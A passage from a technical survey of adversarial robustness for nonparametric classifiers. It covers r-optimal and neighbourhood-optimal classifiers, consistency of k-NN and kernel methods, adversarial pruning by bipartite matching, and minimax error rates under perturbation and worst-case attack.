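The weak features together carry most of the information about the label, so the Bayes classifier relies on them. The attacker can cancel all of them at once, so a classifier that ignores them is more robust, but much less accurate on clean data. If the data distribution and the attacker's budget are based on the same distance, for example spherical Gaussian data and an ℓ2 budget, the same linear classifier is optimal at every budget, and there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

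### Bounds on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching formula to images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, labelled 3 and 7, in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They joined images within 2r of each other in ℓ2 distance and computed the largest matching. For comparison, they trained neural networks on adversarial examples and attacked them with a gradient method.

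The networks' error was above the lower bound, and the gap grew with the attack budget and was widest on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged beyond ℓ2 budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The bound reaches 50%, where no classifier beats guessing, at a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Overlap between the sampled images therefore does not explain why networks fail at such small budgets on CIFAR-10.

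Under ℓ∞, the bound is zero at the usual budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found the classes well separated. No two training images conflict until the budget reaches about 0.37 on MNIST and 0.11 on CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog ran similar calculations on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and report non-zero values at large enough budgets, where no classifier can be fully robust even on the training images.

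On average, the lowest robust error on a sample is no higher than the lowest robust error on the distribution it came from, because the best classifier for the sample can adapt to its particular images. In high dimensions it can be far lower, because the sample is missing most of the images that would conflict with those in it. A bound of zero computed on a sample is therefore only weak evidence that a robust classifier can be learned, though a large bound is strong evidence that none exists.

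### Small attack radii

If the attack radius r is small compared with the scale on which η varies, the r-optimal boundary lies close to the Bayes boundary. To see why in one dimension, suppose a classifier outputs 0 to the left of b and 1 to the right. Under attack it fails on label-1 inputs to the left of b + r and on label-0 inputs to the right of b − r. Moving b slightly to the right adds label-1 inputs near b + r to the failures and removes label-0 inputs near b − r. At the best b these effects cancel, so the density of label-1 inputs at b + r equals the density of label-0 inputs at b − r.

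For example, let inputs between 0 and 1 have density 2x, so that large values are more common, and let η(x) = x. The Bayes boundary is 0.5. The best robust boundary is 0.490 for r = 0.01 and 0.437 for r = 0.05. As r grows, the boundary moves into the sparser region, where fewer inputs are within the attacker's reach. Once r reaches about 0.09, always outputting 1 is better than using any boundary. A formula for small radii can therefore abruptly stop being informative.

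Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bounded the distance between the label regions of the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, for two classes in any dimension and within a bounded part of the space. The distance is at most a constant times r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √r if it can have corners. Both densities must be continuous, and the gap between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

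The proof compares the optimal classifier with a modified one. Suppose the optimal classifier's label-1 region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. Label 0 is more common in the excess, so cutting a ball out of it gains accuracy in proportion to D. The cut also creates a new boundary that the attacker can exploit, which causes a relative loss of about r divided by the ball's radius. Near a corner, the only ball certain to fit has a radius proportional to D, so the cut improves the classifier whenever D² is larger than a constant times r. An optimal classifier cannot be improved, so D is at most of order √r. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, so the loss is proportional to r and D is at most of order r.

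An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was r^(1/(d+2)) for d features, which is almost useless in high dimensions. At r = 0.01 and d = 100, it is 0.96, while √r is 0.1. The constants in the new theorem still depend on the distribution, typically polynomially on d. The rapidly oscillating example does not contradict the theorem, which applies to a fixed distribution as r shrinks, because r in the example is several times larger than the distance between boundaries.

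Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite samples, but it needs about r^(−2d) training points in the smooth case, ignoring constants and logarithms. For r = 0.1, this is 10,000 points with two features and 10²⁰ with ten.

### The neighbourhood-optimal classifier

The r-optimal classifier uses one radius, chosen in advance, for all inputs. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, argued that no single radius suits data whose classes are close together in some places and far apart in others. If the three-position example had a fourth group at position 10, where the label is always 0, an r-optimal classifier with r = 0.6 could put the boundary between positions 2 and 10 anywhere from 2.6 to 9.4. With the boundary at 9.4, an attacker could flip the prediction for an input at 10 with a change of only about 0.6, whereas a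 boundary at 6 would protect that input against any change smaller than 4.

Their alternative is to keep the Bayes classifier's accuracy and get as much robustness as that allows. Let M₁ be the inputs in the support of the data (where data can occur) with η of at least 1/2, and M₀ the inputs in the support with η below 1/2. The neighbourhood-optimal classifier outputs 1 at x if x is at least as close to M₁ as to M₀, and 0 otherwise. On the support, it normally matches the Bayes classifier. Off the support, it outputs the Bayes label of the nearest point in the support, much like a 1-NN classifier that stored every possible input with its Bayes label. In the three-position example, it gives each position its Bayes label and places the boundaries at the midpoints between positions.

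Each supported input x with η(x) > 1/2 also has its own region of required robustness, which replaces the ball of radius r:

V(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) < distance from x′ to the nearest supported point where η ≤ 1/2 }.

The definition for η(x) < 1/2 is symmetric, and inputs with η exactly 1/2 get a region containing only themselves. The classifier's astuteness, measured with these regions in place of balls, equals the Bayes accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no classifier can match the Bayes accuracy while being robust on strictly larger regions at every supported input, though one that matches it can have larger regions at some inputs.

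The regions are smaller than the name suggests when the data have no gaps. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the classifier switches label at 0.5, but the region of an input at 0.2 ends at 0.35, halfway to the boundary, because points beyond that are closer to 0.5 than to 0.2. Inputs near 0.5 have very small regions, so high astuteness in this sense does not imply high astuteness at any fixed r.

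### Which methods converge to it

A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every κ below 1, its astuteness on the shrunken regions Vκ(x) approaches the Bayes accuracy. The region Vκ(x) contains the points x′ for which d(x, x′) is less than κ times the distance from x′ to the other side.

For k-NN, the conditions are that k/n tends to 0 and that k grows faster than log n. Ordinary accuracy needs only the first condition and for k to grow without limit. The stronger condition on k is necessary as well as sufficient. For this target, that answers the question Wang and colleagues left open in 2018 about values of k between a constant and √(dn log n).

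The proof of necessity applies the pocket argument to the example with η(x) = x. If k is at most a fixed multiple of log n, a short interval close enough to 0.5 probably contains a pocket with the wrong majority, and the classifier is not robust at any input whose region contains that pocket.

Setting k to a larger multiple of log n shrinks the interval of η in which wrong majorities persist in large samples, but never removes it. The interval is about 0.29 to 0.71 with k = 10 ln n, and about 0.40 to 0.60 with k = 50 ln n. To remove it, k has to grow faster than log n.

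The proof of sufficiency, like that of the 2018 large-k theorem, uses the fact that the number of sets of points that can decide a vote is polynomial in n. When η stays a fixed distance from 1/2, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks exponentially with k, so if k grows faster than log n, the total chance of error over all the sets tends to 0.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend this argument to other weighted votes. The method must be accurate in the limit, and the weight on distant training points must vanish at every location, not just at typical inputs. A point is "distant" if it lies outside the ball around the location that holds a fixed share p of the data, so the scale adapts to the local density. The largest single weight must also shrink faster than 1/log n for methods where the sets of training points with weight above some threshold are polynomially many.

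A kernel classifier with kernel K and bandwidth h satisfies the requirements if:

- K is decreasing and has a finite integral over the input space;
- h tends to 0 and n·h^d tends to infinity;
- K(cu)/K(u) tends to 0 as u grows, for every c above 1;
- (n/log n)·K(u/h) tends to infinity for every distance u.

The last condition is the new one. Far from the data, a kernel with a very small bandwidth gives nearly all the weight to the nearest training point, whose label may be noise. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−u²), the condition requires the bandwidth h to shrink more slowly than 1/√(ln n). That quantity falls only from 0.38 to 0.22 as n rises from a thousand to a billion, so the bandwidth has to stay large in practice. Histograms fail here because of their empty cells, as they do on separated data.

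Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on synthetic circles of different sizes, with 20% of labels flipped, so the best possible accuracy is 0.8. With an exponential kernel, which decays fast enough, astuteness approached 0.8 for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, more slowly for larger κ. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy also converged but astuteness did not, and it was worse for larger κ. Each result averages three trials of only 20 test points, so the experiment supports the theory's general predictions more than any particular convergence rate.

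### Choosing between the two targets

The r-optimal and neighbourhood-optimal targets coincide when the supported inputs with Bayes label 1 are more than 2r from those with Bayes label 0, even if the labels are noisy. The neighbourhood-optimal classifier then keeps the same label when a supported input changes by up to r, so its astuteness equals the Bayes accuracy, which no classifier can exceed. Otherwise, the r-optimal classifier loses accuracy, and the neighbourhood-optimal classifier loses protection against changes of size up to r.

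The r-optimal classifier gives poor answers when r is large compared with the width of the region a class occupies. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when x is at least 0.8. At r = 0.15, the true rule has astuteness 0.7, while always predicting 0 has astuteness 0.8. Always predicting 0 is therefore r-optimal, even though the labels contain no noise.

Whether this is unreasonable depends on whether the attack changes the true label. Astuteness assumes that it does not. This fits fraud, where a disguised payment is still fraudulent, but it fits an altered image less well if the alteration turns one digit into another. Pydi and Jog contrast astuteness with a second definition of robust error, which compares the output with the true label at the moved input. Under that definition, the true rule has zero error at every budget.

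Astuteness also does not count correct predictions on inputs where the classifier is not robust. Suppose we change the three-position example so that inputs at position 1 always have label 0. At r = 0.6, always outputting 1 has astuteness 0.7, and so does the classifier that outputs 0 between 0.6 and 1.4, and 1 elsewhere. Both are r-optimal, but the first has accuracy 0.7 and the second has accuracy 1. Anyone using this target should therefore break ties by accuracy, which does not lower astuteness.

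The neighbourhood-optimal classifier follows every detail of the Bayes classifier, even those that add almost no accuracy. If position 1 had a probability of one in a million and η = 0.49, it would still have its own label-0 region reaching halfway to positions 0 and 2. Extending the classifier off the support does not help when data can occur everywhere. In the Gaussian example the support is the whole space, so the neighbourhood-optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier, with an error of 36% under attack. The definition fails in the example with label 1 on the rational numbers and 0 on the irrational ones. Both sets come arbitrarily close to every point, so the classifier outputs 1 everywhere and its accuracy is 0.5 instead of 1.

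The r-optimal classifier is the better target when the attack budget is known, and the neighbourhood-optimal classifier is better when the budget is unknown and the gaps between classes vary in width. k-NN approaches the neighbourhood-optimal classifier without using the budget in training if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. On the original three-position data, it converges to the midpoint boundaries, which have astuteness 0 at r = 0.6. Reaching an astuteness of 0.82 requires a training procedure that uses r.

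## Adversarial pruning of the training data

Adversarial pruning deletes the fewest training points needed to make the rest r-separated, meaning that any two points with different labels lie more than 2r apart, where r is the attack radius. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining points. Yang and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a finite-sample version of the r-optimal classifier and a defence for any non-parametric classifier. Wang and colleagues had published a more cautious variant for 1-NN in 2018.

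### The algorithm

For two classes, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every two training points with different labels, and join the pair if the distance is at most 2r. This gives the conflict graph.
2. Find a maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no points.
3. Turn the matching into a minimum vertex cover, a smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every edge.
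4. Delete the cover and train on the remaining points.

Every edge runs between the two classes, so the graph is bipartite, and steps 2 and 3 have fast exact algorithms. An augmenting path starts and ends at unmatched points and alternates between edges outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two sets of edges along the path adds one pair to the matching. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm does this for many short paths at once and takes O(m√n) time for n points and m edges.

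Step 3 starts from the unmatched points with label 1. It repeatedly follows edges to label-0 points and then those points' matched edges back to label-1 points. The cover consists of the label-0 points that this search reaches and the label-1 points that it does not. By Kőnig's theorem, the cover has as many points as the matching has pairs.

In a sample of 100 points with the exact proportions of the three-position example, 30 points have label 1 at position 0, 40 have label 1 at position 2, and position 1 has 12 points with label 1 and 18 with label 0. At r = 0.6, all 18 × 82 = 1,476 pairs of differently labelled points conflict. A maximum matching pairs the 18 label-0 points with 18 label-1 points. Alternating paths from the 64 unmatched points reach every other point, so the minimum vertex cover is the 18 label-0 points. Pruning deletes these, and 1-NN then outputs 1 everywhere, which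 is the r-optimal classifier, with astuteness 0.82. At r = 0.3, the only conflicts are within position 1. Pruning deletes the 12 label-1 points there, and 1-NN then predicts the Bayes label at each position, with astuteness 0.88.

The running time depends on the number of edges, m. In the example every possible edge is present, but the graph is sparse when r is small and the classes are reasonably separate. Yang and colleagues note that if m is proportional to n, the matching takes about n^1.5 steps. Computing the distances can then take longer than the matching, since two classes of 6,000 points each have 36 million pairs between them.

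With two classes, exact pruning never deletes more than half of the data, because deleting the smaller class removes every conflict. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set of points to delete is NP-hard. A greedy method picks any remaining conflicting pair, deletes both points and repeats. Any set that removes every conflict must include at least one point from each of these pairs, so the greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. Yang and colleagues point out that the remaining points are separated. But if 50 points of one class all conflict with 50 of another, the greedy method can delete all 100.

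With three or more classes, pruning also can't always reach the lowest possible robust error, because it produces a classifier with one fixed output per input. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes the lowest robust error, allowing classifiers that output probabilities, with a linear program on a conflict hypergraph, whose edges can join three or more examples. In the earlier triangle example, the program gives an error of 1/2, whereas pruning keeps only one of the three points.

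### What pruning guarantees for 1-NN

After pruning, 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at every remaining training point, since the nearest point with another label is more than 2r away. If a test input is at distance t from the nearest remaining point, the triangle-inequality certificate gives a radius of at least r − t. The guarantee is therefore useful only for test inputs much closer than r to the remaining data.

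Other classifiers benefit less from the pruned data. In a 3-NN classifier, an isolated remaining point can be outvoted by its neighbours, and a decision tree can place a split right beside one. Vos and Verwer (2023) make this criticism of pruning in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* and apply the vertex cover to a trained tree instead. They join two differently labelled points if an attacker could move both into the same leaf, delete the minimum cover, and relabel the leaves to match the remaining points. This labelling has the highest robust accuracy on the training set that the tree's splits allow. Across ten datasets, relabelling improved the average robust accuracy of both single trees and ensembles.

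Deleting training points from nearest-neighbour classifiers is much older than adversarial pruning. Hart's condensed nearest-neighbour rule of 1968 and Gates's reduced rule of 1972 shrink the stored set to save memory and time. They tend to keep points near class boundaries, whereas adversarial pruning deletes points there. Papers by Gottlieb, Kontorovich and co-workers from 2014 and 2015 are closer precursors. They delete points to create a margin between classes because this gives better bounds on the ordinary error of 1-NN.

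### Protecting confident points: the 2018 method

Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected it because, they wrote, it has poor stability even for large samples. In an extreme example, 101 points lie at positions 0, 1, …, 100 with alternating labels, starting and ending with label 1, and r = 0.5, so only neighbouring points conflict. The largest separated subset is the 51 points with label 1, so 1-NN outputs 1 everywhere. If the two end points are removed, the largest subset becomes the 50 points with label 0, and 1-NN outputs 0 everywhere. Astuteness is about a half in both cases, so the instability affects the predicted labels more than the classifier's robustness.

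Their method first protects the points it can trust. (They write r for the separation distance, which is 2r here.) It has two confidence parameters, Δ and δ:

1. For each training point, average the labels of the k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ² training points closest to it. If the average is more than Δ away from 1/2, the majority label is the point's confident label. Otherwise it has none.
2. Protect a training point if its own label equals its confident label and every training point within 2r has the same confident label.
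3. Find the largest r-separated subset that contains all the protected points, and run 1-NN on it.

Two protected points never conflict, because their confident labels would have to match. Step 3 therefore amounts to deleting every point that conflicts with a protected point and finding a minimum vertex cover for the remaining points.

The two methods can give different classifiers. Suppose 10% of inputs are at position 0 and always have label 1, 40% are at 0.45 and have label 1 with probability 0.6, and 50% are at 1 and always have label 0. Let r = 0.3, so inputs at neighbouring positions conflict if their labels differ. With a large sample, plain pruning deletes every label-1 point (34% of the data) and outputs 0 everywhere, with accuracy and astuteness both 0.66. The 2018 method, with Δ below 0.1, protects the points at position 0. It must then delete all the points at 0.45, and 1-NN puts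 the boundary at 0.5. This classifier matches the Bayes accuracy of 0.84, but its astuteness is only 0.60 because inputs at 0.45 are 0.05 from the boundary.

The guarantee covers inputs x that meet two conditions. First, x lies in the (2r + τ)-robust strict interior of its class, so the Bayes classifier is confident throughout a ball of radius 2r + τ around x. Second, the ball of radius τ around x has probability at least of order (d log n + log(1/δ))/n, so it probably contains a training point with the Bayes label. That training point is probably protected, in which case every remaining point with another label is more than 2r away from it.

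From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that the radius at x is at least 2r − 2τ, but the certificate gives only r − τ, half as much. Two remaining points just over 2r apart have the 1-NN boundary halfway between them, so neither can have a radius much above r. With that correction, the method is guaranteed about half the radius of the Bayes classifier in dense regions. This still improves on ordinary 1-NN, whose radius there tends to 0 when labels are noisy.

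Wang and colleagues used heuristic attacks to compare the method with ordinary 1-NN and two adversarially trained versions of 1-NN. With their settings of Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, a point has a confident label only if more than 95% of its nearest neighbours share a label. The method checks about 157 neighbours per point on Halfmoon and MNIST 1 against 7, which have 2,000 training points each, and about 136 on Abalone, which has 500.

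On Halfmoon and Abalone, the modified 1-NN was more accurate than the others at every attack size. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to MNIST having few training points for its 784 features. The tuning may also partly explain it, since they chose each defence's radius for the best validation accuracy against the largest attack. Attacks crafted on substitute models were weaker against every classifier, but the classifiers ranked in a similar order.

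### Convergence to the best astuteness

In 2020, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by a suitable weighted vote is r-consistent on any two-class distribution, including those with noisy labels. The theorem assumes the same condition as for separated classes, that the weight on distant training points vanishes at every location an attacker can reach. Here, though, the average is over the points left after pruning instead of over random inputs.

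Averaging over random inputs would be too strict a requirement here. A random input may fall in a gap that pruning has created, where every remaining point is far away and all the weight has to go to distant points. The classifier needs to be astute only in the regions marked by the remaining points, and a uniform distribution over those points is r-separated by construction.

The following sketch explains why the remaining points are enough. The training points on which the r-optimal classifier is astute form an r-separated set (apart from pairs exactly 2r apart). Pruning keeps the largest r-separated set, so the share of points it keeps is at least about the best possible astuteness. By the argument for separated classes, the weight condition makes the vote astute at most of these points. The result extends to new inputs by covering the data with small balls. Remaining points in the same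 ball share a label, and with enough data the label proportions in each ball are close to the true ones. Moving from a training point to a new input in the same ball slightly reduces the radius of robustness, which the definition of r-consistency allows.

As with separated data, the condition holds for k-NN whenever k/n tends to 0, even with k = 1, and for kernel classifiers whose kernel decays fast enough as the bandwidth shrinks. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

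Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested this on Halfmoon with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08. They pruned with r = 0.1 and measured astuteness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09 with exact attacks. As the sample grew, the astuteness of 1-NN settled at about 0.8 and that of the histogram at about 0.7. The theorem suggests that 0.8 is near the best possible value, which they did not compute. On noiseless data, the histogram settled at 0.5. It may have done better with noise because noise spreads the crescents out, so fewer cells near them are empty.

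### Measured gains and lost accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested pruning with r = 0.3 on the nine two-class datasets of their attack experiments. Their score divides the mean ℓ∞ radius of the defended classifier by that of the undefended one, so a score above 1 is an improvement. They measured each radius with the exact attack for 1-NN and averaged over 100 correctly classified test inputs. They measured accuracy on 200 test inputs.

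| Dataset | Points deleted | 1-NN accuracy before | 1-NN accuracy after | Score: adversarial training | Score: 2018 method | Score: pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 32 of 490 | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Breast cancer | 10 of 483 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Forest cover | 583 of 2,000 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Diabetes | 189 of 568 | 0.695 | 0.660 | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
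| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 4,652 of 12,000 | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | 1,523 of 12,000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Fourclass | 209 of 662 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Halfmoon | 856 of 2,000 | 0.920 | 0.840 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1,879 of 13,007 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

Pruning increased the mean radius on every dataset and never did worse than the 2018 method. The two methods scored the same on four datasets, probably because protecting points changed little or nothing there. For 3-NN, pruning scored between 1.13 and 3.31, while adversarial training scored between 0.68 and 1.06, though these figures rely on the approximate attack.

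The largest score, on diabetes, is also the least impressive, because the pruned 1-NN is no more accurate there than a classifier that always predicts the more common label. Its accuracy is 0.660. Yang and colleagues report in their appendix that 3-NN trained on data pruned at r = 0.5 outputs a single label for this dataset, and its accuracy is also 0.660. A nearly constant classifier has a very large radius, and at r = 0.5 the 1-NN score on diabetes rises to 10.71 while its accuracy stays at 0.660.

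Fourclass has a similar problem, since the radius tripled but a quarter of the test inputs became misclassified. The score excludes these errors because it averages only over inputs that each classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget would count them. Small accuracy differences in the table could easily be noise, as the standard error with 200 test inputs is about three percentage points at an accuracy of 0.8.

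Pruning also helped tree-based classifiers. Yang and colleagues compared it with robust splitting, a defence that accounts for the attacker when choosing each split of a tree. Pruning scored higher on six of the nine datasets for single decision trees and on seven for random forests. On MNIST, however, robust splitting scored 3.97 for single trees, compared with 1.32 for pruning.

### Why adversarial training does little for 1-NN

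Adversarial training is the standard defence for neural networks. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, it means attacking each training point and adding the perturbed copy to the stored data with the original point's label. Yang and colleagues did this once per point, with perturbations of at most 0.3. The 1-NN score was below 1 on eight of the nine datasets, so the defence usually made the classifier less robust.

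Suppose the training set has a label-0 point at 0 and a label-1 point at 1. The 1-NN boundary is at 0.5, and both points have radius 0.5. Now add an adversarial copy of each point just past the boundary, with its original label, so that the copy of the first point is at 0.51 and the copy of the second is at 0.49. The label then changes at 0.245, 0.5 and 0.755, and the radius at both original points falls to 0.245. An input at 0.4, which 1-NN used to label 0, is now closest to the copy at 0.49 and gets label 1.

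Two training points conflict when they have different labels and an attacker can reach the same region from either. Adversarial training can add perturbed copies with both labels to that region, whereas pruning removes one of the points. A neural network trained by gradient methods fits one smooth function to all the perturbed copies, but 1-NN memorises each copy and gives it its own cell.

If the classes are separated by more than 2r, perturbed copies within r of the original training points stay in their own class's region and do less harm. They also help little in high dimensions, because each copy covers only one direction around the original point and the attacker can choose another.

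### Choosing the radius

Yang and colleagues used r = 0.3 on all nine datasets as a compromise between accuracy and robustness, but the best value differs between datasets. On Halfmoon, r = 0.1 raises the mean radius from 0.058 to 0.151 and lowers accuracy only from 0.920 to 0.915. Raising r to 0.3 adds 0.010 to the radius and lowers accuracy by another 7.5 points. On breast cancer, r = 0.1 deletes no training points. At r = 0.5, pruning leaves only one class, or nearly so, in Halfmoon, Fourclass and Fashion-MNIST 0 against 6, and accuracy falls to between 0.48 and 0.57.

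Before any training, the size of the matching gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy that any model can have on a dataset. Vos and Verwer (2021) use this bound in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* to choose attack radii for their experiments. If the matching at some radius is nearly as large as the smaller class, no model can have much higher robust accuracy than one that always predicts the larger class.

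*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024), which uses the same vertex covers against tampering with the training data, avoids building a separate conflict graph for each radius. It sorts all the distances between points with opposite labels once, so the edges of the graph for any radius are the first part of that list. The final choice of radius should still be based on held-out robust accuracy at the attacker's budget, since the matching describes only the training sample.

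A single radius may also suit some parts of the input space and not others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead requires each example to be robust up to a fraction c of its distance to the nearest differently labelled example. For c up to 1/2, the required regions of differently labelled examples do not overlap, so no examples need to be deleted. However, a mislabelled point, which pruning would usually delete, then keeps its own region and shrinks those of its correctly labelled neighbours.

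### Minority classes and uninformative distances

Pruning counts every point equally, so it tends to delete the rarer class wherever the classes overlap, as happens to label 0 in the three-position example. The classifier can then look robust because it never outputs the rare label, as can also happen with a very large k.

Weighting the points is a natural remedy, and for two classes a maximum-flow algorithm can find the cover with the smallest total weight exactly. But weighting cannot produce a compromise that the geometry rules out. In the three-position example, giving each label-0 point a weight above 82/18 (about 4.6) makes pruning delete all 82 label-1 points instead, so 1-NN outputs 0 everywhere.

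Pruning also needs a distance that distinguishes close pairs from distant ones. Under ℓ∞, any two different binary inputs are 1 apart, so either all differently labelled pairs conflict or only identical inputs do. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem on images by using 25 principal-component features. Even with these features, pruning MNIST at r = 0.3 gave a mean radius of only 0.097. Test images probably lie too far from the remaining training images for the bound r − t to help, and the classifier searches by ℓ2 while the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget.

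On raw MNIST pixels, pruning for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 deletes nothing, because differently labelled training images are already separated at that radius and the conflict graph is empty. Yet the exact attack fools 1-NN on many test images within the same budget. Pruning by ℓ2 distance would match the metric 1-NN uses to find neighbours, but fully covering the ℓ∞ budget would require an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, nearly twice the mean robustness radius of 1-NN without pruning.

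## How fast robust error can fall with more data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that certain methods converge to the best possible robustness, but they give no rate, so their theorems don't show how much data is needed to reach a given robust error. Minimax rates address this question. For a given class of distributions, a learning method's worst-case error is its highest expected error on any distribution in the class. The minimax error is the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate describes how it depends on the sample size n and the attack radius r, ignoring constant factors.

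The Hölder smoothness β, one of the two numbers that define the classes used here, limits how fast the label probability η can change. For β up to 1, η differs between two inputs by at most a constant times the β-th power of their distance. If the constant is 1, moving an input by 0.01 can change η by up to 0.01 when β = 1 and up to 0.1 when β = 0.5. For β above 1, η also has derivatives that change at a limited rate.

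The margin exponent α limits how many inputs have nearly random labels. The probability that η lies within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α, so a large α means few such inputs. In the running example with uniform inputs and η(x) = x, both α and β are 1.

Without an attacker, the minimax excess error (the error above the Bayes error) is of order n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) when there are d features. If α = β = 1, halving this error takes four times as much data with two features and 64 times as much with ten.

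### Perturbations that ignore the classifier

Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, derived a rate for k-NN when the test input moves in a way that does not depend on the training sample. They studied moves of length r in a random direction, and also an attacker who knows η but not the classifier. This attacker moves an input to the point within r where η is lowest if label 1 is more likely, and highest otherwise. For β up to 1, the minimax excess error in both cases is of order

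n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) or r^(β(1+α)), whichever is larger,

and k-NN with a suitable k achieves it.

The second term is small for two reasons. First, a move of size r changes η by at most about r^β, so it can change the more likely label only where η is within about r^β of 1/2, and such inputs have probability of order r^(αβ). Second, a wrong prediction on one of these inputs raises the error by only |2η − 1|, which is of order r^β. The second term is therefore of order r^(β(1+α)), the product of these two quantities.

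For smoother problems, where η has bounded fourth derivatives and a non-zero slope at the boundary, Xing and colleagues showed more precisely that the excess error is of order n^(−4/(d+4)) or r², whichever is larger. They describe this as the general formula with β = 2 and α = 1, but only the sample-size term matches, since the general formula would give r⁴ instead of r².

Their expansion also implies that, once the perturbation dominates the error, an attacker who knows η adds 2d times as much error as a random move does. In the example with η(x) = x and r = 0.1, the attacker adds about 0.02 to the Bayes classifier's error and the random move adds 0.01.

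With n training points and d features, perturbations smaller than about n^(−2/(d+4)) leave the order of the error unchanged. For 10,000 points and two features, that threshold is about 0.05. For a larger perturbation of size r, any k from about 1/r² to about n·r^(d/2) gives the same rate. At r = 0.2 with the same data, that range is roughly 25 to 2,000.

Xing and colleagues proved that, when r is small, adding similar random noise to the training inputs does not change k-NN's asymptotic excess error on perturbed test inputs. In their simulation with five features, k-NN trained on noisy inputs was worse for perturbations up to 0.5, but it was better in a test with a perturbation of 3 and 64 training points.

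The same analysis applies to a faster variant of k-NN, which relabels every training point by a vote of its neighbours and then runs 1-NN on the relabelled data. Its output at x is the k-NN output at the training point nearest to x, so it behaves like k-NN on an input that has moved by about n^(−1/d). This shift lowers accuracy by about n^(−2/d), which is worse than the k-NN rate when d is above 4. With ten features and a million points, ignoring constants, the loss from the shift is 0.063 and the k-NN rate is 0.019. On MNIST, the relabelled 1-NN made about 17% more errors than k-NN.

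### Worst-case attacks

The attacker in the definition of astuteness is stronger because they know the trained classifier, so they can find a small region where the vote is wrong, and they also know the true label of the input they are changing.

Knowing the label helps an attacker most where η is near 1/2. Suppose η = 1/2 at x and the classifier outputs both labels within r of x. If an attacker moves x without using the label, the classifier is wrong half the time, which is no worse than the Bayes classifier. An attacker who sees the label can always choose a point with the opposite prediction, so the classifier is always wrong. In the example with η(x) = x and r = 0.1, the Bayes classifier's excess robust error is 0.11 when the attacker sees the label and 0.02 when the attacker doesn't.

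In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang derived the minimax rate for this attacker. They measure robust error in excess of the ordinary Bayes error, not the r-optimal classifier's robust error, so the excess need not vanish as n grows. As in the three-position example, the excess comes from the ordinary excess error, E₀, and the probability that an input lies within r of a point with a different prediction, which they call the boundary susceptibility probability, B. The excess is always between (E₀ + B)/2 and E₀ + B.

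The proof considers each input separately:

1. If the classifier gives only one label within r of x, an attack changes nothing. The excess at x is 0 if this is the Bayes label and |2η(x) − 1| otherwise, exactly as in E₀.
2. If it gives both labels within r of x, the attacker always wins. The Bayes error at x is 1/2 − |η(x) − 1/2|, so the excess is 1/2 + |η(x) − 1/2|, which lies between 1/2 and 1.

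In the example, E₀ is 0 and B is 0.2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 0.2, and the actual excess is 0.11.

The minimax rate is the sum of the usual sample-size term and an attack term:

| Condition | Attack term |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r·log(e/r) |
| αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1, or αβ > 1 | r |

The attack term does not depend on n. For some distributions in the class, even a learner who knew the distribution exactly could not avoid it.

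For β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the worst-case attack term is 0.01^0.75, or about 0.03. For perturbations that ignore the classifier, the corresponding term is 0.01^1.5, or 0.001. More data helps little once the sample-size term falls below the attack term. The next table gives the sample sizes at which this happens for the same β, α and r, ignoring constants.

| Features | Worst-case attack | Perturbation that ignores the classifier |
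|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

With two features, 10,000 points may therefore be about as useful as ten million, but with ten, the shortage of data is the larger problem at any realistic sample size.

### Erase a region or pay for its boundary

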